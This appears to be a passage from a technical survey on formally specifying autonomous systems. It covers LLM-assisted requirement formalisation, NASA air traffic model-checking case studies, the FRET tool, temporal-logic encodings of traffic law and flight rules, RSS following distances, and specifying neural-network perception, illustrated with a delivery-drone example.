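These findings are preliminary, and the published summary gives no scores, number of participants or names of models. The agents' task was also much broader than translating a given sentence, so their failures do not contradict the good results on the spacecraft requirements. But those requirements came from finished projects, whose engineers had already made the design decisions. Until someone has designed the interface, a translator has no interface table in which to look up variables.

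One reply is that a model can also help with the decisions. Other participants at the same seminar said language models are good at offering several readings of an ambiguous requirement, while people remain responsible for choosing between them. Galois' *Generative AI for Specifications* proposes an assistant that suggests candidate specifications and tracks the designer's choices and constraints. *LTLGuard* describes LLMon, a tool by Cohen and colleagues that has a model produce several readings and then shows the user traces on which the readings differ.

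This could work well for the drone. "Must land within a minute" might mean that the drone touches down within 60 seconds, as in R1, or that it also stays down. A trace in which the drone lands and then takes off again with a dying battery separates the two readings. The owner can reject that trace without knowing any logic, and nobody has to think of it in advance. But the model must generate the second reading, and none of the experiments described here measured how often a model generates the intended reading.

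The person answering also needs to know the subject. One of the seminar's working groups, which included Zave, called it a bad idea for non-experts to use a language model to help describe a system's environment, since they can't evaluate what it produces. The group thought the same help was valuable for experts, for instance in finding failure scenarios they had overlooked. Another group warned against letting one model write both the code and the specification, because the two may then match while containing the same mistake.

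### What a perfect translator would leave unsolved

An ambiguous sentence has no single correct formula, so even a perfect translator would have to ask what the writer meant. If the owner confirmed that the drone must be on the ground at some moment within 60 seconds, the translator would produce R1 every time. It would also translate R2 correctly, even though no drone can guarantee both R1 and R2 when the pads may all stay occupied. Its formulas would not account for a cold battery that lasts only 45 seconds or a child standing on the pad, because the requirements mention neither.

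## Case reports from aerospace projects

The translators in those experiments worked from sentences that somebody else had written, and only the resulting formulas were scored. Reports from whole projects also cover the work before and after translation: deciding what to write down, building a model to check it against, and acting on the result. When Rozier calls specification a bottleneck, she cites working hours from two NASA studies of air traffic control.

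### Two studies of air traffic control

The first study concerned the Automated Airspace Concept, a plan for air traffic control that detects and resolves conflicts between aircraft at three levels. Its designers had used only ordinary English to describe how the components should cooperate. *Formal Specification and Verification of a Coordination Protocol* turns this description into a model for the model checker NuSMV and presents two sets of formulas. One set tests the model itself. For the drone, such a formula might state that the battery can go low, which rules out a vacuous pass of R1. The other set describes safe operation, as R1 does.

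The researchers analysed two counterexamples in which the components interacted in ways nobody had expected, and the system's engineers changed the design. According to Rozier, who took part, people spent over 100 hours preparing the inputs, and the model checker then ran for less than 10 hours.

The second study, *Model Checking at Scale* (Gario, Cimatti and colleagues, 2016), examined whether ground controllers should keep all aircraft apart or some aircraft should do this for themselves with onboard equipment. The designs it considered differed in six respects, including which aircraft gives way, how much of their planned routes aircraft share, and whether an aircraft can hand the job back to ground controllers. These choices allowed 20,250 combinations, from which NASA's specialists picked 1,620 to study in full.

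The team built one model with adjustable parts and generated the 1,620 versions from it. Each part had contracts, which are LTL formulas stating what the part guarantees and what it assumes about its surroundings. A tool first proved that the parts' contracts, more than 130 in total, together imply the contract of the whole, and then checked each part against its own contracts. When the team changed one part, it only had to recheck that part.

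The model divides the future into four windows, from "current" to "far", and records only whether the planned paths of two aircraft come too close in each window, without using distances or speeds. Before checking any design, the team removed the separation controllers' rules from the model and confirmed that aircraft could then get too close and also recover. If aircraft could never get too close, every design would have passed its safety checks vacuously.

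NASA's system designers validated the results, which included problematic designs they knew about and others they did not. The results also showed that the designs needed additional assumptions for when an aircraft hands responsibility for separation to the ground, for instance when it asks for backup. Assumption A about the drone's landing pads is the same kind of repair.

### Where the hours went

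For the second study, Rozier reports over 1,000 person-hours of preparation. Each of the 1,620 checks then took about five minutes, for a total of about 135 hours of computing. She adds that validation and further analysis, such as working out which combinations of faults cause a failure, took several hours per design, "but still far less time than specification".

This is true of a single design but probably not of the whole study. If "several" means three, the 1,620 designs needed almost 5,000 hours of computing, compared with her estimate of just over 2,000 person-hours to prepare all the analyses. Preparation may still have been the bottleneck, because computers are cheaper than engineers and can work on many designs at once.

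The hours cover both models and formulas, and Gario and colleagues call modelling the most expensive part of the process. But part of their modelling consisted of writing contracts, which are specifications. They found that the work forced them to define precisely what every component must do, and that this raised questions about how to divide responsibilities. Time spent on such questions would be hard to classify as either modelling or specification.

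The second study took about 37 minutes per design (a thousand hours over 1,620 designs), compared with 100 hours for the single concept in the first study. The designs shared most of their parts, so this reduction depends on having many similar systems to check. *More Scalable LTL Model Checking via Discovering Design-Space Dependencies (D3)*, by Dureja and Rozier, presents a later algorithm that reduces computing time by skipping redundant checks. In tests that included the same 1,620 models, it ran up to 9.4 times faster than checking every pair of model and formula separately. It does not reduce the time people spend preparing the inputs.

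### Specification patterns

Specification writers can save time by reusing formulas instead of writing each one from scratch. In 1998 Matthew Dwyer and his colleagues proposed a catalogue of specification patterns, modelled on the design patterns that programmers reuse. Each pattern has a name, a purpose, a formula in a particular logic, a scope (the stretch of time in which it applies) and links to related patterns.

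The response pattern, G(P → F Q), is very common and means that whenever P happens, Q happens then or later. R1 is a response pattern with a time limit. Sascha Konrad and Betty Cheng published a set of real-time patterns in 2005. Forgetting the G was the most common writing mistake in Greenman's experiment. An engineer who fills in *low* and *landed* in the pattern can't make that mistake, but she can still pick the wrong pattern.

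Rozier writes that engineers can't freely combine the patterns in the original catalogue, and that its formulas often disagree with the informal definitions printed beside them. Later researchers rebuilt the patterns as automata, so any pattern works with any scope. But engineers often find it more natural to think in timelines than in automata, and checks such as satisfiability are easier to run on formulas.

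She also proposes sorting patterns by their job instead of their logical form. In her experience of monitoring aircraft in operation, rules fall into five groups:

- Ranges: a laser altimeter has a ceiling above which nobody should trust its readings.
- Rates: if a sensor shows the aircraft falling faster than gravity allows, the sensor is wrong.
- Relationships: three altimeters should agree, apart from noise.
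- Control sequences: after a take-off command, the engines start, the aircraft taxis, and then it climbs.
- Consistency: the flight computer and the autopilot should agree on the next waypoint.

A list like this could prompt an engineer to look for rules she hasn't written, which a catalogue of formulas can't do. In 2016 the groups were still informal, and Rozier planned to define them precisely.

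### R1 in FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) develops the idea of patterns into a small language called FRETish. Engineers type a sentence in restricted English and the tool turns it into temporal logic. Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language*, describe the language and extend it. R1 becomes:

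*whenever low the drone shall within 60 seconds satisfy landed*

| Field | What it states | In R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The modes of operation in which the requirement applies | Left out, so it applies throughout |
| Condition | What triggers the requirement | whenever low |
| Component | The part of the system that must comply | the drone |
| Timing | When the response must hold | within 60 seconds |
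| Response | What must be true | satisfy landed |

The tool builds the formula from the inside out:

1. The timing "within 60 seconds" turns the response into F[0,60] landed.
2. The scope is empty, so this part stays as it is. With a scope such as "in delivery mode", the tool would make the obligation end when the mode does.
3. The condition "whenever low" wraps the result in G(low → …), which gives R1.

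FRET's original language had eight kinds of scope, ten kinds of timing, and a condition that could be present or absent, which makes 160 combinations. FRET works out the formula for each combination in advance and then only inserts the names, so the same sentence always produces the same formula. This was not true of the language models in Newcomb and Ochoa's tests.

An engineer still has to know what the words mean in FRETish. "When" and "if" are synonyms of "upon", which refers to the moment the condition becomes true. *When low the drone shall within 60 seconds satisfy landed* is therefore a weaker requirement than R1. Suppose the battery goes low and the drone lands 30 seconds later, then takes off again and hovers until it falls. This satisfies the "when" version, because the drone landed once within the limit, but violates R1. The owner wrote "when the battery gets low", so the weaker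 formula is arguably the more literal translation.

The default timing is also surprising. If the engineer leaves out "within 60 seconds", FRET defaults to "eventually", which lets the drone hover for ten minutes. To help engineers notice such surprises, the editor displays an explanation of the requirement next to the formula, and FRET has a simulator for testing requirements.

FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realizable. In FRETish, R2 is *whenever landed the drone shall immediately satisfy pad*. R1 and R2 together fail the check, as they did in the game against the environment. The engineer has to state correctly which signals the drone controls. If she lists *pad* among them by mistake, the check misses the conflict, because the modeled drone can free a pad whenever it needs one.

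### Checking the translator

A mistake in one of FRET's stored formulas would affect every requirement that uses it. Mavridou and colleagues proved that their algorithm always finishes and produces a well-formed formula, but a well-formed formula can have the wrong meaning, as the language-model experiments showed. To test the meaning, they generated over 7,000 small random models, used a separate method to work out whether each one should satisfy a given requirement, and compared the answers with a model checker's.

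These tests exposed a mistake that the researchers think a person could easily have missed. For a requirement that applies in a certain mode, an early version of the formula imposed no constraint if the mode never ended. A drone that entered delivery mode and never left it could have broken every delivery rule without violating the formulas. The mistake came from using the word "optional" instead of "weak" in an intermediate language. The researchers, who made this mistake despite designing specification languages professionally, conclude that nobody should rely on manual effort alone to write formulas for analysis tools.

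### Requirements with probabilities

The 2025 extension was designed mainly to let engineers specify how likely a response must be. A camera that looks for other aircraft on the runway will sometimes miss one, so it could not meet a requirement to detect them every time. With the new field, the drone's rule could read: *whenever low the drone shall with probability > 0.99 within 60 seconds satisfy landed*.

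The position of the probability in the formula changes what the rule requires. If it came at the front, the whole rule would have to hold with a probability above 0.99. A drone whose battery goes low on one flight in 200 could then pass without ever landing in an emergency, because it would still obey the rule on 99.5% of flights. Mavridou and colleagues avoid this by putting the probability after the condition, so that it applies to the landings themselves. How strict the resulting formula is isn't obvious from the English. The chance of landing in time must exceed 0.99 from every low-battery situation that can arise, so one rare situation with a 50% chance is enough to violate it.

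The researchers then tried to express requirements from four sources:

| Source | Expressed in FRETish |
|---|---|
| Collection behind a 2008 catalogue of probabilistic patterns | 108 of 133 |
| Papers that cite the catalogue | 175 of 199 |
| Public set of benchmark problems | 30 of 38 |
| Aerospace company RTX: automatic taxiing, take-off and landing | 21 of 21 |

The total is 334 of 391, or 85%. The 391 exclude properties that need a different logic, so the share of all probabilistic requirements would be lower. Many of the items were also already formulas. Success with those shows that the language is expressive enough, but it is little evidence of how easily an engineer could formalize a vague sentence.

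By the paper's itemised counts, 49 of the 57 failures involved time limits or nested temporal operators (its summary gives 44), and the other eight involved one probability inside another. FRETish can state "within 60 seconds" but not "between 10 and 60 seconds from now". It also cannot put a deadline on "until", as in "the drone keeps its lights on until it lands, which it does within 60 seconds". An engineer can split that sentence into one requirement about the lights and one about the landing, but this does not work when probabilities are involved, because a 99% chance of meeting each requirement guarantees only a 98% chance of meeting both.

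The RTX requirements are the most informative about industrial practice. It took about 30 hours of discussion over several months to agree that the formulas matched the intended meaning of 21 requirements, even though the company's representative was an expert in formal logic. RTX reported that FRET makes the task accessible to typical engineers, but that conditions and modes require a deeper understanding than a novice's intuition provides.

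In one published example, the English requirement and its FRETish version still don't match. The English says a runway intrusion must be detected with a probability "greater than 0.99%", while the FRETish version has 0.9999. A detector that misses 99 intrusions in 100 would meet the English requirement as written. The mismatch is presumably accidental, but FRET stores the original English only as a comment, so a person has to notice when the two disagree.

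The RTX requirements also differ from those in the literature. A third of them applied only in a particular mode, such as automatic take-off, compared with 7 of the 313 from the literature. RTX found this surprising because modes are common in control software. Mavridou and colleagues mention that modes were also more frequent in two earlier FRET studies, one of ten challenge problems from Lockheed Martin and one of a mechanical lung ventilator. A tool tested only on published examples could therefore do well without supporting modes, which industry often needs.

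### What a late fault costs

Advocates of this early effort often justify it by the cost of repairing faults late. Rozier quotes Air Force estimates that 70% of faults arise in the early phases and that a late repair costs 300 to 1,000 times as much as an early one. For the cost figures, she cites two symposium presentations by J. A. Hoffman, from 2015 and 2016, one on contracts for Simulink models and the other on a challenge problem for unmanned vehicles. Judging by their titles, neither is a study of repair costs, so the figures may well come from an older source that she doesn't name.

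Without that source, nobody can tell which projects the figures describe, what counted as a fault, or whether the cost includes damage as well as repair. Earlier checks all missed the faults found in operation, so these faults may be harder to find and repair than the average fault caught at the start. If so, the ratio partly reflects a difference between the faults, and catching a late fault early would save less than the ratio implies. Fixed costs also inflate the ratio. If any change to a certified aircraft requires a new round of tests, even correcting a single wrong number will look very expensive.

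Early specification can be worthwhile even without a factor of 1,000. In the first air traffic study, a little over 100 hours of preparation led to two counterexamples that made engineers change the design. The work saved as much time as it took if each flaw would have taken about 50 hours longer to deal with later. That is plausible for a system that directs aircraft, but it is still a guess, because engineers might have found both flaws soon afterwards in an ordinary review.

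### How typical these projects are

The NASA studies involved designs that engineers were actually considering, which is unusual in the research literature. For *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) searched Google Scholar for work published between 2007 and May 2018 and found 63 of the 156 papers they examined relevant. About half used model checking, three used theorem proving and three used runtime monitoring. The examples include football-playing robots, foraging swarms and a domestic assistant in a test house. They criticise the lack of realistic case studies not tuned to suit a particular formalism, and they found few projects that progressed from a formal model to running code.

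It also counted more studies that formally specify the system (56) than studies that specify the properties it should have (41). Some of the studies that don't specify such properties check only for deadlock, where the system gets stuck. An engineer can check for deadlock without asking anyone what the system is for, so these studies give little evidence about how hard it is to capture what people want.

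Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, cites a survey of industrial projects in which formalising requirements was the most common formal technique. Sogokon and colleagues find that formal specification is not widespread in industry. The two findings are compatible if the survey covered only projects that had already chosen formal methods. Sogokon and colleagues cite a driverless airport shuttle as a success for formal methods, but they also report Jean-Raymond Abrial's warning that a badly written or missing requirements document is one of the main problems in applying such methods.

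Most of these reports come from people with a stake in the method. Rozier worked on both air traffic studies and cites them as evidence for her own argument. FRET's developers helped to evaluate FRET, and one of their co-authors works for RTX, the company whose favourable comments they quote. Marie Farrell helped to write the 2019 survey, the probabilistic extension of FRET and a report on using FRET for an aircraft engine controller. This overlap is hard to avoid, because people who know a tool well are often the only ones able to use it on a large project. The reports also include failures, such as the 57 requirements that FRETish couldn't express. But they offer no comparison with other methods. No second team worked on the same air traffic concept with careful English and ordinary reviews, so we can't know how many of the same problems it would have found, or in how many hours.

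## Case reports on formalising traffic law and flight rules

Engineers on the aerospace projects could ask the author of a requirement what it meant, and could change it if no design met it. The maker of a driverless car or a delivery drone also has to obey traffic law or the Rules of the Air, which it can't renegotiate. These rules already exist in writing, but they were written for people, who fill in a great deal as they read.

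Much of what people fill in is the meaning of open terms. Drivers must take "reasonable care" and must not "endanger" others, but the law doesn't define the distance at which danger begins. Sogokon and colleagues report that any reading of "reasonable care" has to follow social norms, which may change. They add that the instructor in a driving test supplies an interpretation and watches for violations, as a monitor would. The vagueness also serves a purpose because, as Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues explain in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, courts must be able to judge cases with little evidence, and an exact distance is of little use if nobody measured it. They think exact rules make sense for driverless cars because these do record distances.

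Some rules depend directly on human judgement. For example, certain aviation requirements refer to what a pilot of a given skill level can do, and Sogokon and colleagues consider these impossible to formalise at present. Other rules have unwritten exceptions, or conflict with each other in situations where a person would know immediately which to follow.

### Three passages from the Rules of the Air

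The Rules of the Air are about 15,000 words long, and Sogokon and colleagues think it impractical to formalise all of them. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Webster, Fisher and colleagues chose a few rules and used the model checker SPIN to test a model of a drone's control system against them. Sogokon and colleagues list three passages. Two aircraft approaching head-on and in danger of colliding must each turn right. An aircraft near an aerodrome must make all its turns to the left unless told otherwise. No aircraft may taxi at an aerodrome without permission.

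Even these need decisions. Somebody has to define when *danger* is true, for instance. The first two passages also conflict if an engineer translates them word for word:

G((head-on ∧ danger) → turn right)

G((near aerodrome ∧ turning ∧ ¬told otherwise) → turn left)

If two drones meet head-on beside an aerodrome and have no instructions from a controller, one formula requires a right turn and the other forbids it. As with R1 and R2, no drone can guarantee both. A pilot would turn right, because avoiding a collision matters more than following the traffic pattern, but the formulas need to state that exception explicitly.

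*Realizability* checks can find such conflicts once the rules are written in logic. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) similarly proposes turning each road traffic rule into a timed model and running the models in parallel to find conflicts.

### What "endangered" means when overtaking

In Germany, a driver who moves into the left lane to overtake must not endanger any road user behind. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, split the formalisation of this rule into two jobs. "Codification" puts the sentence into logic and leaves its legal terms undefined. "Concretisation" then defines those terms by positions, speeds and accelerations. The codified rule is short:

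G(begin-overtaking → sd-rear)

Here *sd-rear* means that the car keeps a safe distance from the vehicle behind it. The team included researchers in robot law from the University of Würzburg, and its legal analysis supports this reading. The law allows a car to make the driver behind slow down, provided she can do so safely. The distance is safe if the following car could stop in time after an emergency stop by the car in front. The law doesn't fix this distance, which depends on the road surface and both speeds.

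The other proposition, *begin-overtaking*, is true from the moment the car touches the lane divider until it is entirely in the next lane. The researchers wrote their definitions in Isabelle, a theorem prover that checks each step of a proof, and generated the monitoring program from them. Their proofs connect the definitions to the program, but no theorem prover can check the step from "endangered" to *sd-rear*, which remains a legal opinion.

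A second rule tells the overtaking driver to return to the right lane "as soon as possible", which became

G(merging ↔ safe-to-return).

The double arrow means "exactly when". *Merging* is true only at the moment when the car touches the divider on its way back, so *safe-to-return* must be true at that moment and false immediately afterwards, even though the gap to the overtaken car is still growing. The formula works only if *safe-to-return* is defined to behave this way, and a lawyer who gave "safe to return" its everyday meaning would misread it.

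### How often human drivers break the formalised rules

Maierhofer and colleagues formalised a set of motorway rules in MTL, drawing on German traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, 2020) similarly formalised rules for dual carriageways in LTL.

Formalising the rule against passing on the right means encoding several exceptions and defining vague terms numerically. A car may not drive faster than traffic in the lanes to its left, but it may go slightly faster if that traffic is queuing, slow-moving or congested. It may also go faster, and not just slightly, if a broad lane marking separates them, or if the car is still on an access ramp and the traffic is flowing. The formalisation defines "slightly" as less than 20 km/h faster and a "queue" as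 at least three vehicles travelling at no more than 60 km/h.

The researchers then checked more than 2,500 recorded vehicles, each for several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that obeyed it |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Do not brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
| Do not pass on the right | 99.2% |
| Do not impede the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| All eight rules tested | 36.6% |

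Nearly two thirds of the drivers broke at least one rule within a few seconds. The formula for safe distance was lenient. It assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 10 m/s², about as much as good tyres can manage on a dry road. If both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), it requires a gap of only 11 metres. With a more human reaction time of one second, it would require 32 metres, and more drivers would have failed. Every driver passed another rule, about leaving a lane free for ambulances in a traffic jam, but only vacuously, because the recordings contained no jams.

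A formalised junction rule may be stricter than the law. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff found that about 90% of vehicles obeyed their stop-sign rule, although most never came to a stop sign. Those that broke the rule often rolled through slowly, or stopped on the line or just past it. The formula requires a car to stand still for three seconds within a metre of the line, whereas the sign, as they summarise it, requires drivers to stop and give way, so a driver who stops for two seconds violates the formula but arguably not the law.

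The junction rules also define "endanger" differently from the overtaking rules, which allowed a car to make another slow down safely. At a junction, a car endangers another if it makes the other brake at 1 m/s² or more within 15 metres. It also endangers the other if it is in the area where their paths cross less than a second before the other arrives, or enters that area within half a second of the other leaving. The two definitions belong to different paragraphs of the same regulations, so they don't necessarily contradict each other, but an engineer can't use one definition for both.

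The researchers write each rule in precise ordinary language before translating it into logic, so that lawyers can check the work. This is sensible, given how badly people did in experiments on reading formulas, but it leaves the translation into logic unchecked. In the motorway paper, the prose definition of unnecessary braking is correct, but the printed formula has the form "if the car is slowing down, then …" instead of "the car is slowing down and …". With the "if", a car cruising at a steady speed counts as braking unnecessarily. The program that produced the results presumably used the correct definition, since otherwise almost every vehicle would have failed.

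### Deriving a safe following distance

In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated driving systems, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It gives exact definitions of five common-sense rules instead of translating a country's traffic law. A car must not hit another from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must treat right of way as something other drivers give, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

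The rule about hitting a car from behind requires a minimum following distance. Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and the front car suddenly brakes. The derivation assumes the worst at every step:

1. The front car brakes as hard as it can, at 8 m/s². It stops after v²/(2 × 8) = 400/16 = 25 metres.
2. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond and might be accelerating at 3 m/s² during that time. It covers 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 10.4 metres and reaches 21.5 m/s.
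3. The rear car then brakes at a rate b and stops after another 21.5²/(2b) metres.
4. The rear car is the faster one until both have stopped, so the gap keeps shrinking until then. The cars don't collide if the gap at the start was larger than the difference between the two stopping distances.

In general, with v_r and v_f for the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ for the response time, a for the acceleration and b_f for the front car's braking, the minimum distance is

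d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f),

or zero if this comes out negative.

The minimum distance now depends on b, the braking the rear car is certain to achieve. At 4 m/s², step 3 takes 57.8 metres and the minimum distance is 10.4 + 57.8 − 25, or about 43 metres. At 6 m/s², step 3 takes 38.5 metres and the minimum is about 24. The derivation is equally valid for both values. For comparison, the two-second gap that British drivers learn is 40 metres at this speed. The formula Maierhofer and colleagues used for motorways, which leaves out the acceleration in step 2 and assumes much harder braking, gives 7 metres.

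Suppose the engineers choose 6 m/s², but on a wet road the car can brake at only 4 m/s². Starting 24 metres behind, it hits the stationary car in front at about 12 m/s, or 45 km/h. If they choose 4 m/s² instead, the car leaves a larger gap and takes up more of a crowded road. Other drivers will use the gap to change lanes, and each time the car has to drop back. Disputes about whether an RSS car is safe or too cautious are therefore mostly about this number, which the proof does not help to choose.

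### Does it prevent collisions or settle blame?

Sogokon and colleagues report the criticism that RSS focuses on keeping the automated car from causing an accident, and so from being blamed for one, rather than on avoiding accidents altogether. In the wet-road example, the rear car is clearly at fault because the rules required it to brake at 6 m/s² and it didn't, but the people in both cars are still hurt. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that RSS has no legal basis because it isn't derived from any national law. A car that follows RSS perfectly could therefore still break the law.

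One reply is that no car can guarantee to avoid every collision. A car waiting in a traffic jam can do nothing about a lorry that hits it from behind, so a rule that forbids all collisions is unrealizable. Any guarantee has to include assumptions about other drivers, which are explicit in RSS. If every car obeys the rules and can brake as assumed, none of them collide. Another reply is that the fifth rule requires a car to avoid accidents that would be somebody else's fault, if it can do so without causing another. Both replies seem right, but the assumption that other drivers obey the rules often fails on a real motorway, where more than a third of the recorded drivers did not keep even a very lenient distance. Preventing collisions then depends largely on the fifth rule, which is harder to state exactly than a following distance.

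In a talk on software for manufacturing and automated driving, *製造業の現場と自動運転の未来を支えるソフトウェア技術* (2024), Ichiro Hasuo of Japan's National Institute of Informatics describes each Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rule as having two parts. The first is a condition to maintain, such as the minimum distance. The second is a "proper response", such as braking, for when the car is about to violate that condition. A proof shows that the car avoids a collision if it starts the response while the condition still holds. After a crash, investigators can therefore look for the party that broke a rule, and Hasuo counts this help in assigning blame among the benefits. Hasuo also suggests using the rules in safety standards and to set insurance premiums.

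Hasuo's own extension of RSS addresses another weakness of the original rules, under which a car can avoid every collision and still fail to get where it needs to go. Hasuo proves rules for the whole manoeuvre, including its goal. In his example, a car has to cross to the hard shoulder and stop at a particular place, with other vehicles in the way. In one simulation, a car with the original rules stayed safe but never reached the shoulder, while a car with the extended rules slowed down, merged behind the other traffic and stopped where it should. In another, the car with the extended rules accelerated, merged in front and arrived sooner than a car with the original rules.

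These are demonstrations by a team that works with the carmaker Mazda and was preparing to found a company. The extended rules make RSS more useful, but they still assume that other road users behave in certain ways. They also take a lot of work to write, which Hasuo estimates at about one person-month for each driving scenario. Hasuo expects that different traffic laws and customs will need different rules.

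### Rulebooks: deciding which rule yields

Singapore's driving handbooks advise drivers to leave a gap of one metre when passing a parked car, and forbid them to cross a double white line. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that a driverless car can't follow both rules when a car is badly parked beside such a line, unless the lane is unusually wide.

In 2019 Andrea Censi and his colleagues proposed "rulebooks" for situations like this. A rulebook is a set of rules together with a ranking. Each rule gives every possible route a score for how badly the route violates it, where zero means not at all. One route is better than another if, wherever it scores worse on some rule, it scores better on a rule that ranks higher. Suppose the car is 60 centimetres short of the room it needs:

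| Option | Gap too small by | Over the line by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past | 60 cm | 0 | None |
| Cross the line | 0 | 60 cm | None |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | Until the parked car leaves |

Each option breaks exactly one of three rules: leave a metre, stay behind the line, and keep moving. The car will break whichever ranks lowest. If the engineers rank "keep moving" lowest, the car may wait behind the parked car for hours, even though that ranking sounds cautious. The ranking can also leave two rules unordered. If the first two rules are unordered and both rank below "keep moving", the rulebook permits the car to pass either by leaving less than a metre or by crossing the line.

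Under a strict ranking that puts the gap rule above the line rule, one more centimetre of clearance justifies crossing the line by any distance, even into the path of oncoming traffic. A higher rule against collisions prevents the worst cases, and engineers can also write the gap rule to ignore very small shortfalls. But somebody still has to decide on the ranking, because the rulebook only records it.

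Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a car that could continue only by breaking traffic law to put itself into a state of minimal risk, which usually means stopping safely. The car can then propose a manoeuvre to a human supervisor, who may approve it remotely. The law also requires the car's accident-avoidance system to put protecting human life first when harm is unavoidable.

### Who decides what "careful" means

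Regulators now state the general duty in terms as open-ended as those in the old rules. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* cites the safety vision of WP.29, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle regulations, which says that automated vehicles should cause no reasonably foreseeable and preventable accidents resulting in injury or death. A monitor cannot evaluate "foreseeable" or "preventable" as propositions.

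UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that keep their lane automatically on motorways, replaces some of this with numbers. At 60 km/h it requires a gap of 1.6 seconds, or about 27 metres. The RSS formula at that speed gives 33 metres with the cautious value for braking and 19 with the bolder one, so the regulators' figure lies between them. The regulation also defines which collisions with a slower car cutting in are preventable. The automated car must avoid the collision if the time left before impact is more than

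v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second, and if the other car's sideways movement was visible for long enough. With a difference of 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The 6 is a braking rate in m/s² and the 0.35 allows for a delay before full braking. On this one manoeuvre, then, the regulators themselves chose the contested parameter. UN working groups have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving in general, which relies more on a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the maker's system is safe enough.

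Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no such numbers. A self-driving vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally", and it counts as legal if its risk of committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. This is more realistic than requiring G(no offence), which a single badly parked car can make impossible to satisfy. For safety, the Act requires the government to write a statement of principles, consult on it and lay it before Parliament. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". That standard is higher than the average driver's, so a company couldn't defend a short following distance by showing that most people on the motorway keep a shorter one.

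British courts have long judged dangerous driving against almost the same phrase, but they do so after the event, for a particular driver on a particular road. An engineer must choose between 4 and 6 m/s² before the car is on the road. In practice the company will choose a value and defend it when it applies for authorisation, and officials will accept or reject it. If the car later hits somebody on a wet road, investigators and perhaps a court will examine the choice again.

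## Specifying components that learn from data

A minimum following distance is useful only if the car can detect the vehicle in front of it. Many automated cars detect vehicles with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers set these numbers by training the network on examples, rather than writing rules for recognising a car.

The delivery drone needs such a network to avoid landing on people. Suppose its engineers add the signal *person*, which is true when somebody is on the landing pad, and a new requirement:

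R4 is the formula G((¬landed ∧ person) → X ¬landed). It requires that whenever the drone is in the air and somebody is on the pad, the drone is still in the air at the next step.

They also have to strengthen assumption A, because R1 would be impossible to meet if someone refused to leave the pad. The logic of R4 is no harder than that of R3, but *person* is hard to define because the drone must identify people from camera images alone.

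### Examples in place of a definition

The driving images in *RBT4DNN* (Mozumder, Toledo and colleagues, 2025) measure 900 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a list of 691,200 numbers. A definition of *person* over pixels would have to separate the lists that show somebody on the pad from all the others. *CAMUS* (2019) points out that nobody can even describe which lists look like a real scene.

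Defining "pedestrian" through other words doesn't help. An engineer could write that a pedestrian has a head, a torso, arms and legs, but would then have to define those terms. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) calls this the grounding problem.

Engineers collect images, have people label them, and train a neural network until its answers mostly agree with the labels. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, observe that people use machine learning because they cannot write clear requirements. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) even describes working without an explicit specification as an advantage of these methods.

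But labels give the correct classification only for the images that have them. Suppose every person in the drone's training images is a standing adult. One network might classify a crouching child as a person and another might classify the same child as a parcel, though both agree with every label. The training data doesn't rule out the second network. In the notation M ⊨ ϕ, the engineers have a system M but no specification ϕ for it to satisfy.

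### What engineers can still specify exactly

A network often outputs only a few numbers, and limits on these are easy to write. "Never command a descent faster than 3 metres per second" is an exact requirement for any camera image. A requirement can also describe the inputs exactly if they are measured quantities. For a network that sets the drone's speed from its height, engineers could require a descent of at most 1 metre per second below 5 metres, and use a tool to try to prove this for every height in that range.

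A neural network may come without a specification, but engineers often know the critical distance to an obstacle or the critical dose of a drug. Ekaterina Komendantskaya, in a talk summarised by Chechik and colleagues, calls such cases a "sweet spot" for formal verification. She has used Vehicle, a language for writing properties of neural networks, to verify a simple autonomous car that a network steers with imperfect information.

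Local robustness is an exact property that does apply to images. It requires that no change below a stated size, such as one step in each colour value, alters the network's output. But the permitted changes are almost invisible, and the original output doesn't have to be correct. A network that labels a picture of a child as a parcel is still robust if it gives every slightly altered version of the picture the same label.

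### Working back from the whole system

In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Sanjit Seshia and his colleagues ask how to specify a learned module. They suggest starting with a requirement on the whole system, which engineers can often write, and deriving the module's requirements from it.

The system-level requirement for the drone is R4. Suppose the drone descends at 2 metres per second, takes half a second to react and needs another metre to stop. It then travels 2 metres after the network reports a person. People can be 2 metres tall, so the report has to come before the drone has descended to 4 metres above the pad. If people are recognisable in the camera's images from 10 metres, the network has 6 metres of descent, or 3 seconds, in which to detect somebody. At ten images a second, the camera takes 30 images in that time, so the network must report a person in at least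 one of them when somebody is on the pad.

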